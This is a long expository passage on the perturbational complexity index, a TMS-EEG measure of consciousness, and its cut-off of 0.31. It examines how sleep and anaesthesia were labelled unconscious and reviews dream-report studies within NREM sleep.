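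The strong pulse filled much more of the matrix, but many areas switched on together and stayed on, so most rows were similar enough to be copied from others. A measure of spread alone would have put this sleeper close to wakefulness. The response was a slow wave like those that occur spontaneously in deep sleep. *Triggering sleep slow waves by transcranial magnetic stimulation* (2007) had shown that, with suitable settings, each pulse can set off one large slow wave that starts under the coil and spreads.

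Anaesthetics produce the same two patterns. In *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015) found that the response stayed at the stimulated site under propofol, while a large, uniform wave spread across the cortex under xenon. PCI averaged 0.24 with propofol and 0.17 with xenon.

The formula does not work if the pulse has hardly any effect, because the matrix then contains almost no ones, H is close to zero, and the division becomes unstable. Casali and colleagues say that PCI is reliable only when the pulse produces a significant response, which is a practical problem when the cortex under the coil is damaged.

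### The reference values

The 2013 study included 32 healthy volunteers. All were recorded awake, and 24 were also recorded in NREM sleep or under one of three anaesthetics, with six in each group. The table gives their values, followed by those of 20 patients.

| Condition | People | Range of PCI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.55 |
| Light propofol sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.39 |
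| NREM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.24 |
| Midazolam, unresponsive | 6 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.28 |
| Propofol, unresponsive | 6 | 0.13–0.30 | 0.23 |
| Xenon, unresponsive | 6 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.23 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 | 0.24 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.39 |
| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 | 0.43 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57 |

Among the healthy volunteers, the lowest waking PCI (0.44) was well above the highest value from anyone classed as unconscious (0.31). The two groups did not overlap, whereas measures of consciousness often differ between groups on average but overlap for many individuals. In wakefulness, PCI also did not depend significantly on which of five cortical sites received the pulse, how strong the pulse was, or whether the volunteer's eyes were open.

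Casali and colleagues also calculated how PCI builds up over the 300 milliseconds after stimulation. At first it grew at a similar rate in every condition. After about 100 milliseconds, it kept growing in people who were awake but levelled off in the others. A signal needs roughly this long to travel between distant brain areas and back, so the result fits the idea that unconscious brains lack sustained interaction.

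The highest PCI values among unconscious subjects came from people given midazolam or xenon, and no sleeper scored above 0.28. Leaving the sleepers out would therefore not have changed the boundary of 0.31, which a later benchmark study adopted as a cut-off. The sleep results instead helped Casali and colleagues argue that PCI captures something common to every kind of unconsciousness, because it fell to the same level in natural sleep as under drugs that act on the brain in different ways. Sleep was the only healthy, drug-free condition in which they took consciousness to be absent.

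One volunteer provided recordings from every stage of sleep. PCI was 0.39 in stage 1, as the person drifted off, and 0.46 in REM sleep. When woken from REM sleep, the volunteer reported a dream. The REM value was within the waking range, as one would expect if PCI tracks consciousness rather than wakefulness, but it was near the bottom of that range and is a single value from one person.

Ketamine provides better evidence on the same point. It makes people unresponsive, but they often describe dreams afterwards. Sarasso and colleagues gave it to six volunteers, who could not be roused while under the drug. Their PCI ranged from 0.35 to 0.55, not significantly different from their waking values, and all six later reported long, vivid dreams. These results are hard to explain if PCI measures only responsiveness. The volunteers' EEG also showed occasional large slow waves, so occasional slow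 waves are not enough to lower PCI.

### The patients

The patients had all been in a coma and had since recovered to different degrees. To classify them, the researchers examined each one four times in a week with the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised, a standard set of tests of how a patient reacts to sounds, objects and instructions. Repeated testing was important because such patients can respond one day and not the next.

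Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes but show only reflexes. Those in a minimally conscious state cannot communicate, but they sometimes follow a moving object with their eyes or obey a simple command. Patients who have emerged from that state can communicate again, despite severe disabilities. People with locked-in syndrome are fully aware but almost completely paralysed. The two patients with it in this study communicated by moving their eyes up and down.

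PCI put these groups in the expected order. The locked-in patients scored as high as healthy people who were awake, even though they could barely move. All six vegetative patients fell within the range of the sleeping and anaesthetised volunteers, and every patient in the other groups scored above it. But the margin was narrow, since the highest vegetative value was 0.31 and the lowest minimally conscious value was 0.32.

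Casali and colleagues called their 2013 study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for tests on a larger, independent sample. They also wanted PCI measured in patients who appear vegetative but whose brain activity changes when they are asked to imagine something. A 2006 brain-scanning study by Adrian Owen and colleagues had shown that such patients exist, which makes the vegetative state a doubtful example of unconsciousness. Even so, Casali and colleagues listed it, with NREM sleep and anaesthesia, among conditions in which consciousness was "unambiguously lost".

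The evidence is therefore stronger for the label "conscious" than for the label "unconscious". A locked-in patient who answers questions is certainly conscious, and so is a healthy volunteer who is awake. The vegetative patients count as unconscious because their behavior showed no sign of consciousness. To interpret a low PCI in such a patient, a doctor has to rely on the healthy volunteers who had low values, and on the assumption that those volunteers were experiencing nothing at the time.

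### How the sleepers came to count as unconscious

Casali and colleagues applied their new index to existing sleep recordings from the 2005 experiment and a later study of REM sleep. The volunteers first received about 250 pulses aimed at the right premotor cortex while awake. The researchers waited until each volunteer had been in N3 for more than five minutes, then repeated the procedure at the same strength. Four of the six also received stronger pulses during sleep, aimed at the sensorimotor cortex at the midline.

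The methods section does not mention waking anyone from N3 to ask about experience. The supplement's listed figures and tables cover the algorithm, the responses to the pulses, the stimulation settings and the patients, and none is described as containing sleep reports. The 2005 paper mentions that the volunteers had not noticed the pulses, but a dreamer can also fail to notice a pulse, so this shows only that they were disconnected from their surroundings. As evidence that consciousness fades, Massimini and colleagues relied on earlier research in which people woken from NREM sleep early in the night often reported little or no experience.

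Casali and colleagues therefore classed the six sleepers as unconscious because of their sleep stage. Their 2013 paper is inconsistent about how certain this classification is. In the example with the two pulse strengths, they write that consciousness "tends to fade" in NREM sleep early in the night, but when they describe the study design, they treat sleep as a condition in which the level of consciousness "was known". The only sleeper whose report they mention described a dream after REM sleep. This confirmed that consciousness was present in REM sleep, but no report confirmed that it was absent in N3.

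Awakening studies suggest how risky the assumption was. *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* gives an apparently inflated figure of 77% for awakenings from N3 that ended in a report of unconsciousness. Even at that rate, the chance that all six sleepers would give such a report is 0.77⁶, or about one in five. At the 21% that Stucky found for reports of no experience in N3, the chance is about one in 12,000. The rate would have to be 89% for an even chance.

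This calculation is rough. The six volunteers were probably recorded early in the night, when people report experiences less often, and the averages also include awakenings at other times. A report of an experience would also not show that the sleeper had been conscious throughout the recording, because people who are woken describe only the last few moments. Pulses in the 2005 experiment came a little over two seconds apart, so 250 of them took about nine minutes, and PCI summarises that whole period. If experience came and went during that time, the averaged response would mix conscious and unconscious sleep.

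The labels for anaesthesia have a different weakness. The researchers classed volunteers as unconscious when they no longer responded to mild prodding or shaking, but a person under anaesthesia may be conscious and unable to respond. The paper opens with this warning, and it is the reason for wanting an index like PCI. Sarasso and colleagues partly addressed this by questioning their volunteers afterwards. None of the 12 who had received propofol or xenon described an experience, although one from the xenon group had an impression of having felt something just before waking. They summarise these answers as "no conscious experience and/or no recall", which doesn't distinguish between volunteers who had been unconscious and those who had forgotten, though they consider it unlikely that all of them forgot.

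The best argument for the 2013 labels is that the results agree so well. People in deep sleep and people under three different anaesthetics all had low values, while people who were awake, or who later described vivid dreams, had higher ones. If the six sleepers had been having dreams as rich as those under ketamine, their PCI would probably not have stayed below 0.28. This is good evidence that they were not dreaming vividly, but much weaker evidence that they had no experience at all. Nobody in the study was known to have a minimal experience, so a PCI of 0.24 could indicate either no consciousness or very little. The low values cannot show which, because the study used the sleepers to establish what low values mean.

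It would have been practical to wake the sleepers and ask what they had experienced, as a later study, *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*, did with six volunteers over 29 nights. Researchers sent pulses to the parietal cortex after at least three minutes of NREM sleep and woke the volunteer at the end of each session, up to 16 times a night. Volunteers who recalled no content also had to say whether they were sure. The researchers could then sort recordings from the same stage of sleep by what each sleeper reported.

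## The 0.31 cut-off and the rule that no report means no consciousness

The 2013 study showed that PCI is lower in sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, but a doctor assessing a single patient also needs to know which values count as low. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) supplied a cut-off in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*. Unresponsive patients cannot confirm a measurement's result, so the researchers first studied a benchmark group of 150 people who could describe their experience, either at the time or later. They then applied the cut-off from this group to 81 patients who could not communicate.

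### How the benchmark produced the cut-off

The benchmark group consisted of healthy volunteers and brain-injured patients who could communicate. Casarotto and colleagues labelled each recording as conscious if the person reported an experience, immediately or after a delay, and as unconscious if the person gave no report. They write that these people could "confirm the presence or absence of consciousness" in this way.

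*Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness* (Lee, Sanz and colleagues, 2022) lists the conditions on each side of the cut-off. The last column shows what the rule relies on in each case.

| Condition | Label | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Wakefulness, including brain-injured patients who can communicate | Conscious | Immediate report |
| REM sleep | Conscious | Report after waking |
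| Ketamine anaesthesia | Conscious | Report after the drug |
| NREM sleep | Unconscious | No report after waking |
| Midazolam, propofol or xenon anaesthesia | Unconscious | No report after the drug |

Because delayed reports are allowed, people who later report dreaming in REM sleep or under ketamine count as conscious. A rule based on behaviour would have put them in the unconscious group, since they do not respond to the experimenter while dreaming.

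Researchers often stimulate several sites in the same person and compare only the highest PCI with the cut-off. A low value at one site may mean only that the cortex there is damaged, whereas a high value at any site shows that the brain can produce a complex response. But testing more sites can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, so the comparison is fair only if researchers test patients about as thoroughly as they tested the benchmark group.

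Casarotto and colleagues chose the cut-off by receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis. *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, a study of a different EEG measure, explains the procedure. For every possible cut-off, the researcher calculates the hit rate (the proportion of conscious recordings above it) and the false alarm rate (the proportion of unconscious recordings above it), and plots one against the other. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 for a measure no better than chance and 1 if some cut-off separates the two groups without error.

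With the values from the 2013 study and the anaesthesia study by Sarasso and colleagues, a cut-off of 0.25 would class some sleepers as conscious, because their values reached 0.28. A cut-off of 0.40 would class some of the people who dreamed under ketamine as unconscious, because their values were as low as 0.35. A cut-off of 0.31 produces no errors, since nobody the researchers took to be unconscious scored higher.

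But a cut-off of 0.33 would separate these volunteers equally well. When two groups don't overlap, any cut-off in the gap between them separates them perfectly, and we can't tell from the data which one is right. The choice can still matter for patients. In 2013 the lowest value from a minimally conscious patient was 0.32, which is above 0.31 but below 0.33. Putting the cut-off at the bottom of the gap means presuming that patients with intermediate values are conscious.

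### What 100% accuracy means

In the benchmark group, the cut-off had 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity. Sensitivity is the proportion of conscious people whom a test classes as conscious, and specificity is the proportion of unconscious people whom it classes as unconscious. With labels from the no-report rule, though, the researchers actually measured two slightly different proportions:

- how many people who reported an experience had a PCI above 0.31, and
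- how many people who reported none had a PCI of 0.31 or below.

Both were 100%, so PCI agreed with every report, but it tracked consciousness perfectly only if all the reports were right. A report could be wrong because someone invented a dream on waking, or had an experience and did not report it. The second error is more worrying, because people forget dreams easily and some may not think a faint experience worth mentioning.

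As with the six sleepers in 2013, the low scores make forgotten vivid dreams unlikely, because such dreams would probably have pushed some people above 0.31. But the scores can't rule out an experience that leaves PCI low. A person who had one and reported nothing would be put in the unconscious group, and their low score would count as a correct classification.

Casarotto and colleagues also chose the cut-off using the same 150 people in whom it proved perfect, which tends to make any test look better than it is, so evidence from new people is more informative. In 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7%), PCI was above the cut-off. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, a later study of 24 brain-injured patients, found the same for 11 of 12 such patients. Across the two studies, PCI detected 47 of 50 patients in whom doctors had seen some sign of consciousness,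 which strongly supports the cut-off's sensitivity.

The other three patients scored at or below the cut-off although they sometimes behaved as if they were conscious. Their condition fluctuates, so they may have been unconscious during the recording, or conscious with a low PCI. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a patient is unconscious, even if every label in the benchmark was correct.

Data from patients cannot test the cut-off's specificity in the same way. Among those in a vegetative state, 9 of 43 in the 2016 study and 4 of 11 in the later one scored above the cut-off. If these 13 patients were unconscious, their scores are false positives. Both studies suggest that they may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour does not show. This is reasonable, because doctors know that some patients who appear vegetative are conscious, and it would be dangerous to ignore the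 possibility. But it means no PCI value from a vegetative patient could count against the index, because a low value fits the diagnosis and a high value suggests that the diagnosis missed consciousness. The evidence that unconscious people score low therefore has to come from the sleepers and anaesthetised volunteers in the benchmark group.

### Is anaesthesia an independent reference?

Someone who doubts that sleepers are unconscious might still accept that the anaesthetised volunteers were. Surgeons operate on people under propofol, so general anaesthesia may seem a more certain case of unconsciousness than sleep. In that case, researchers could set the cut-off without the sleepers, since some anaesthetised volunteers in the 2013 study scored higher than any sleeper.

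The volunteers in the study by Sarasso and colleagues were in a deeper state than ordinary sleep. All 18 reached 6 on the Ramsay scale, a standard measure of sedation. This is the highest score, at which a person does not respond to any external stimulus. These are the results, together with what the volunteers said afterwards.

| Drug | People | PCI awake | PCI under the drug | Report afterwards |
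|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 6 | 0.42–0.59 | 0.20–0.30 | No experience |
| Xenon | 6 | 0.44–0.53 | 0.08–0.24 | No experience, but one impression of having felt something |
| Ketamine | 6 | 0.41–0.58 | 0.35–0.55 | Long, vivid dreams |

The three groups were equally unresponsive, so only the reports distinguish ketamine from the other two drugs. People given propofol or xenon were classed as unconscious because they gave no report of experience, which is the same rule used for sleep. The anaesthesia data therefore cover new people and new drugs but don't provide a new way of knowing that someone is unconscious.

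The rule is in some respects less reliable here than for sleepers woken by a tone. The volunteers first had to recover from the drug, and they gave their reports a few minutes after they began responding again. The 150 to 200 pulses had taken another five to eight minutes before that. By the time the volunteers reported, an experience could have been over for much longer than a dream that a tone interrupts.

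Drugs can also impair memory directly. Doctors use midazolam partly because patients remember little of what happens while it is acting, so a missing report after midazolam is especially weak evidence of unconsciousness. During surgery, the isolated forearm technique uses a cuff to keep muscle relaxant out of one arm, so that the patient can still move that hand. Lee and colleagues note that a minority of patients under general anaesthesia move the hand on command and remember nothing when they wake. Doctors treat following a command as a sign of consciousness in brain-injured patients. By that standard, these surgical patients were conscious, but the no-report rule would class them as unconscious.

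This shows that a missing report after anaesthesia can result from amnesia. It doesn't show that the volunteers under propofol or xenon were conscious. They were deeply unresponsive, and nobody has suggested that they could have squeezed a hand.

One answer is also hard to classify as either a report or no report. The volunteer in the xenon group who had an impression of having felt something, but could not say what, described what sleep researchers call a white dream. If the rule counted this as a report, someone with a PCI of 0.24 or less would belong in the conscious group, and PCI would no longer separate the groups perfectly. The impression concerned the time just before waking, so it probably came from the recovery period, after the pulses had stopped, but the rule does not cover such judgements about timing.

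Sleep and anaesthesia are also not fully independent in the brain. Sarasso and colleagues attribute the low PCI under propofol and xenon to OFF-periods, the silences that also interrupt cortical activity in deep sleep. Propofol strengthens inhibition, which silences neurons near the stimulated site soon after the pulse. Xenon opens potassium channels, which probably makes large areas of cortex fall silent together, as they do in slow-wave sleep. Ketamine has neither effect, and it raises acetylcholine, a chemical that is also abundant in REM sleep. The agreement between sleep, propofol and xenon is therefore good evidence that OFF-periods lower PCI. But because all three conditions share this mechanism, their agreement cannot show whether OFF-periods also remove all experience.

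### Waking people from sedation

A group in Turku, Finland, adapted serial awakening to anaesthetics. In the first experiment of *Foundations of Human Consciousness* (Scheinin, Kantonen and colleagues, 2021), 39 healthy young men received either propofol or the sedative dexmedetomidine. They heard sentences over headphones and squeezed one of two handles to indicate whether the last word made sense. The researchers raised the dose in steps until a man responded to none of ten sentences, then kept it constant for at least 13 minutes.

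With the drug still running, they called the man by name and, if necessary, shook his shoulder. If he responded, they immediately asked whether he had been dreaming. They interviewed him in more detail after a brain scan, then left him alone to become unresponsive again and repeated the procedure. In a second experiment, 37 of the same men stayed awake for at least 30 hours, fell asleep in the scanner, and gave interviews after being woken from N1, N2 and N3.

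Two judges sorted the interviews into reports of specific content, "white reports" of an experience whose content the man could not recall, and reports of no recalled experience. Most of the men had experiences while unresponsive, usually ones that came from within, as dreams do. Scheinin and colleagues conclude that unresponsiveness "rarely denoted unconsciousness" and add that complete unconsciousness is difficult to confirm in an experiment.

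These results seem to conflict with those of Sarasso and colleagues, whose six volunteers under propofol reported no experiences. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If half of all people under propofol had experiences they could report, all six volunteers would report nothing in only one of 64 such experiments (0.5⁶). This calculation is rough because the majority in the Turku study covers two drugs as well as sleep.

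Two differences between the studies probably matter more. The men in Turku had received just enough of the drug to stop responding, and many could be roused by a voice, while the volunteers in the earlier study were much more deeply anaesthetised, which may have ended their experiences. The men in Turku also answered their first question within moments of waking, while the other volunteers answered after recovering from the drug, when some may have forgotten experiences they'd had. Researchers could estimate how much people forget by questioning lightly sedated volunteers immediately, and again once the drug has worn off.

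Scheinin and colleagues designed their own analysis so that it did not require them to judge anyone unconscious. They compared men who were aware of their surroundings with men who were disconnected from them, whether or not the disconnected men had been dreaming. A man who recalled nothing could therefore stay in the disconnected group without the researchers deciding whether he had experienced anything. But this comparison can only identify what the brain needs for awareness of the surroundings, not what the brain needs for experience in general.

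In *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep*, Valli, Radek and colleagues (2023) compared the same people's experiences under sedation and in NREM sleep. They expected the experiences to be similar because the two states share neural pathways. This is another reason to be cautious about using one state to confirm that the other is unconscious.

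### How the labels reach later measures

PCI requires a magnetic stimulator, at least 60 electrodes and a lot of computation, so other researchers have looked for measures that are easier to use. They need people whose state is already known to develop and test these measures, and several have used the same kinds of sleepers and anaesthetised volunteers.

Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to produce two scores from the EEG, one for arousal (how awake a person is) and one for awareness (whether the person has subjective experience). The training data came from people whose states the researchers had labelled high or low on each scale. They labelled awareness low for propofol, xenon and NREM sleep without a reported experience, and high for ketamine, wakefulness and REM sleep with a dream. A table in the paper presents these labels simply as the awareness of each state, with a note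 that the entry for propofol and xenon does not take the isolated forearm technique into account.

The network was tested on people whose data had not been used to train it. In sleep recordings from six volunteers, it separated low from high awareness almost perfectly (area under the ROC curve 0.995). But it is not clear that the network had learned to detect awareness, because all of the low-awareness recordings and none of the high-awareness ones came from NREM sleep. A network that had learned only to recognise NREM sleep would have received the same score.

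The network classified awareness under anaesthesia from single pulses correctly 80% of the time when trained on anaesthesia alone, and 88% when trained on sleep as well. Sleep and anaesthesia evidently share features that distinguish the low group from the high group. Those features could belong to unconsciousness, or they could be slow waves and OFF-periods, which would be equally useful to the network whether or not a few of the people had some experience.

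Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, tried to do without the magnetic pulse. They simulated a brain of 84 connected regions and varied the strength of the connections. With weak connections the regions behaved independently, and with strong ones they settled into a fixed pattern. At intermediate strengths, spontaneous activity kept changing from one pattern to another, a property the researchers call "fluidity". A simulated pulse also had its most complex effects at these strengths, which suggested that an ordinary EEG recording might contain much of the information in PCI.

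They tested the idea on existing recordings from 15 people, five for each of the drugs that Sarasso and colleagues had used. They treated reports on waking as the "ground truth" for conscious experience. Fluidity was lower than in wakefulness in all ten people given propofol or xenon. Results under ketamine were inconsistent, and one person had higher fluidity than when awake. A measure of the complexity of spontaneous activity separated wakefulness from anaesthesia in all five people given propofol, but in only three of the five given xenon.

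Breyton and colleagues also found that their measures agreed with PCI and its 0.31 cut-off. This result is not independent of the measures' agreement with reports, because the cut-off comes from a benchmark that used the no-report rule, and the 15 people appear to be volunteers from the study by Sarasso and colleagues. If someone under propofol had a faint experience and did not report it, the reports, PCI and the new measures would all be wrong in the same way, and their agreement would not reveal the error.

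The wording has also become firmer in later papers, with no new evidence about these states to justify the change. When Sarasso and colleagues summarised their volunteers' answers, they allowed that the volunteers might have forgotten their experiences. Lee and colleagues reduced this to a minus sign for awareness in a table, and Breyton and colleagues made it part of a ground truth.

According to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by an international group of experts, a faster version of the index called PCI^ST needs fewer electrodes and much less computation, and its sensitivity of 91.9% is only slightly lower than that of standard PCI. The review counts it as an advantage that PCI^ST still finds high complexity in some vegetative patients. This shows that the two versions agree, but not whether either is right about those patients.

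### The case for the rule

Researchers need a standard for deciding who is conscious, and the alternatives to reports are worse. If they relied on responsiveness, they would have to class dreamers as unconscious. If they relied on the EEG, they would have to assume that certain brain waves exclude experience, which is part of what they want to find out. If they used a theory of consciousness to classify people, they could not then use those classifications to test the theory. Reports at least come from the person whose experience is in question. Sarasso and colleagues acknowledge that people forget dreams and invent them, but argue that asking people systematically is the only available way to study consciousness beyond responsiveness.

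They also give reasons to trust their volunteers. All were healthy and had no memory problems, each had received a single drug, and the researchers questioned them within minutes of recovery. It would be surprising if all 12 people who had received propofol or xenon had forgotten a vivid dream, when all six who had received ketamine remembered one. The ketamine volunteers are unlikely to have invented their dreams, since they described extended stories and confirmed them an hour later. Four of the six also had hallucinations as they recovered, but could distinguish these from the long dream before.

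The strongest argument for the rule is that it led to a result that responsiveness alone could not have produced. The P3b, a late brain response to an unexpected sound, disappears under both ketamine and propofol, and communication from the front of the brain to the back declines under both, so neither of these proposed markers separates the two drugs. PCI does separate them, in line with the volunteers' reports, and a researcher who ignored delayed reports would never have discovered that it measures more than responsiveness.

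Some evidence does not depend on the rule. The expert review reports that PCI^ST predicts which brain-injured patients will recover consciousness. Doctors can check such a prediction by observing the patient months later, without deciding whether a sleeping volunteer was conscious. This makes the measurement useful even if some benchmark labels are wrong. But a patient who later recovers may have been unconscious during the recording, so a correct prediction does not show where the boundary of consciousness lies.

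All of these arguments support the rule that a report means consciousness better than the rule that no report means no consciousness. A long dream described after ketamine is good evidence of consciousness, but a missing report after propofol or deep sleep shows only that the person remembered no experience. This may be enough for many clinical purposes, since a doctor who finds a PCI of 0.50 in an unresponsive patient has good reason to suspect consciousness, and at 0.25 still knows that the patient's brain responds like those of people who reported nothing.

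## Comparing sleepers within the same sleep stage

Sleeping and waking brains differ in many ways that may have little to do with consciousness. An awake person keeps track of their surroundings and is ready to act. The levels of chemicals that control how easily neurons fire also differ between sleep and wakefulness. A marker that separates wakefulness from NREM sleep could reflect any of these differences. For example, the neural network that Lee and colleagues trained may only detect NREM sleep.

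People woken from the same stage of sleep sometimes report an experience and sometimes report none, so researchers can compare the two cases. If a marker differs between them, the general difference between waking and sleeping cannot be the reason. Other differences can still affect the comparison, because NREM sleep varies in depth from minute to minute and a report depends on memory as well as experience.

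### Magnetic pulses before an awakening

In *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness* (2016), Nieminen and colleagues made this comparison using magnetic pulses, repeatedly waking six volunteers over 29 nights. They aimed the pulses at the upper parietal cortex near the midline because their earlier recordings had suggested that activity towards the back of the brain differs between sleepers who report an experience and those who do not.

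The researchers questioned the volunteers 244 times after NREM sleep. They discarded 21 answers because the volunteer was too confused or had woken during the pulses, 29 because the volunteer was unsure, and 7 because the recording was poor. In the remaining 187 awakenings, volunteers described an experience 70 times (37%), said they had experienced something but could not recall what 39 times (21%), and reported no experience 78 times (42%). The researchers counted experiences with forgotten content as conscious, so they compared 109 awakenings with a reported experience to 78 without one. They analysed only pulses from the last 30 seconds before each awakening, when the state of the brain was most likely to match the report.

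In both groups, the pulse produced a large, slow wave typical of NREM sleep. About 200 milliseconds after the pulse, this wave was larger when the volunteer later reported no experience.

The researchers also measured how long the pulse controlled the timing of each brain rhythm, that is, how long the rhythm's peaks and troughs kept coming at the same moments after every pulse. The pulse controlled the alpha rhythm (8 to 13 cycles per second) for 159 milliseconds before no-experience reports, 190 before reports of experience and 226 in wakefulness. At higher frequencies, the duration did not differ significantly between the two kinds of report. The shorter alpha duration, like the earlier finding, is what one would expect if bistability had been stronger before no-experience reports.

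Longer dream reports also tended to follow smaller waves, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.21). Wave size accounted for only about 4% of the variation in report length.

As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with pulses from 2 to 2.5 minutes before each awakening and found no significant differences. This suggests that the report reflects the sleeper's last moments before waking. It also counts against the idea that no-experience reports simply come from deeper parts of the night, since a lasting difference in depth should also have appeared two minutes earlier. However, there were about a sixth fewer of these earlier pulses, and the correlation with report length was only slightly weaker (r = 0.15). The researchers did not test whether the effect was smaller at two minutes than just before waking.

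The study was small, and one decision about the data may have favoured a positive result. After four nights, the sixth volunteer's responses did not fit the others' pattern. The researchers suspected that the pulses were too weak to trigger slow waves, so they strengthened them and analysed only the later nights. Their reason is plausible, but they made the change after seeing how responses related to reports. Results were similar when they analysed N2 and N3 separately, so the difference did not arise merely because no-experience reports came more often from N3.

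Two further analyses of pulses in NREM sleep give mixed support. *Connectivity differences between consciousness and unconsciousness in non-rapid eye movement sleep* reports that slow rhythms (below 4 cycles per second) followed the pulse less consistently when sleepers had an experience to report. This fits the finding by Nieminen and colleagues, because a pulse that reliably triggers a slow wave also fixes the timing of slow rhythms. The influence of frontal areas on parietal areas, and of parietal areas on frontal areas, did not differ between sleep with and without an experience to report.

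*Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* uses data from seven volunteers in the same sleep experiment to propose fast activity of 30 to 40 cycles per second as a marker of consciousness. After a pulse, this activity was weaker than in wakefulness when volunteers reported no experience, but not when they reported one. A marker of consciousness should differ between these two kinds of report, but when they were compared directly, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

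### Minutes of pulses, seconds of report

Nieminen and colleagues measured the size of the response and how long its timing stayed fixed. None of these results are PCI values because, as they note, each awakening provided too few pulses to calculate PCI. A pulse every 2 to 2.3 seconds gives about 14 in half a minute, while PCI recordings use roughly 150 to 250 over several minutes.

A sleeper's report and a PCI value cover different periods. If a recording of 250 pulses ended with an awakening, only about 6% of the pulses would fall in the last half minute. The sleeper might have dreamed for several minutes earlier in the recording but report nothing, or might report a dream that had only just begun.

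Averaging can also hide an experience that comes and goes. If a sleeper is conscious for a fraction f of the pulses, the averaged response is

average = f × (response while conscious) + (1 − f) × (response while unconscious)

Suppose the brain's response to a pulse includes late activity in distant areas only when the sleeper is conscious. If the sleeper is conscious for a quarter of the pulses, averaging shrinks this late activity to a quarter of its size. It may then fail the significance test and enter the PCI matrix as zeros. The slow waves from the rest of the recording start out larger and shrink much less. Someone who was conscious for a minute or two of a nine-minute recording could therefore have a low PCI.

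Researchers could reduce this problem by combining data from the last half minute before each of many awakenings. The data from Nieminen and colleagues contain an average of 198 pulses per volunteer before reports of experience and 154 before reports of no experience. That would be about enough to calculate one PCI value per person for each kind of report, although the numbers varied between volunteers and the pulses came from different nights. These values would show whether PCI itself rises when a sleeper in N2 or N3 has an experience to report.

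### Slow activity at the back of the brain

Researchers can collect many more awakenings if they record the EEG without magnetic pulses. The best-known study of this kind is *The neural correlates of dreaming* by Siclari, Baird and colleagues (2017). They recorded 32 sleepers with 256 electrodes and compared activity before different reports. According to *Exploring the neural correlates of dream phenomenology and altered states of consciousness*, slow activity was weaker and fast activity stronger at the back of the brain before N2 awakenings that produced dream reports. Fast activity was also stronger in parts of the frontal and temporal cortex. The researchers confirmed the pattern for N2 and N3 in a separate group, whether or not the sleepers could recall what they had experienced.

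The researchers then used activity in this posterior "hot zone" to predict whether seven sleepers would report a dream. They monitored the sleepers' EEG in real time and woke them when activity in the zone reached certain levels. According to Scientific American, the predictions were 87% accurate. This is stronger evidence than a difference found afterwards, because the researchers made each prediction before hearing the report.

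The prediction can still succeed simply because it tracks how deeply people are sleeping. Slow activity defines the depth of NREM sleep, so a sleeper whose slow activity has just fallen is probably sleeping more lightly, and people report more experiences from lighter sleep. Comparing sleepers within the same stage does not remove this difference. Under the current rules, slow waves may fill anything from 20% to 100% of a half-minute of N3, so two sleepers in N3 can differ fivefold in the feature that defines the stage.

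Another possibility is that the hot zone helps people remember dreams. *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet* points out that the zone includes the temporo-parietal junction, a region involved in memory for events. People who often recall dreams have more activity there than people who rarely do, both awake and asleep, and damage to the region can end dream reports. The result for sleepers who could not recall any content partly answers this objection, because the pattern does not depend on remembering what a dream was about. But these sleepers still remembered having an experience, and someone who forgot even that would have reported no experience.

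### A blinded test

Wong, Noreika and colleagues (2020), in *The Dream Catcher experiment*, tested whether researchers could recognise dreaming from the EEG. One team in Finland woke volunteers from N2 and N3 during the first few hours of the night. A second team, which had no access to the volunteers' reports, received 54 one-minute recordings from nine of them. Three of each person's recordings preceded a dream report, and three preceded a report of dreamless sleep.

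The first team matched the recordings for the proportions of N2 and N3 sleep. It used only "static" dreams, in which nothing changes, and left out experiences whose content the sleeper had forgotten. The analysts had to sort the recordings into two groups, using earlier findings on the strength of brain rhythms. After each attempt, they received more information.

| Step | New information for the analysts | Correct decisions | Accuracy |
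|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29 of 54 | 54% |
| 2 | Pairs from one person, one dreaming and one dreamless | 16 of 27 | 59% |
| 3 | All six recordings from each person | 16 of 27 | 59% |
| 4 | Which three of each person's recordings had the same kind of report | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| 5 | Which 27 recordings overall had the same kind of report | 0 of 1 | 0% |

None of these results differed significantly from guessing. In the first step, the computer mostly sorted the recordings by person. When the analysts learned which recordings formed pairs, they found that the computer had put both recordings in the same group for 24 of the 27 pairs, although one was dreaming and the other dreamless. Individual differences in the EEG were evidently much larger than any difference due to dreaming.

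By the last step, the analysts only had to say which of two sets of recordings preceded dream reports. They used the hot-zone measures from 2017 and a measure of slow activity from another study, and all of them indicated the wrong set. Slow activity was slightly stronger before dream reports, the opposite of the earlier finding. One wrong choice between two options is weak evidence, but the result is hard to reconcile with a strong and general marker of dreaming.

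With nine people, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a very large effect, of at least 1.3 standard deviations, and could easily have missed a moderate one. It also used far fewer electrodes than the 2017 study, so the analysts could locate brain activity less precisely. Static dreams may also differ less from dreamless sleep than vivid dreams do, although they are a better test for anyone interested in simple forms of experience.

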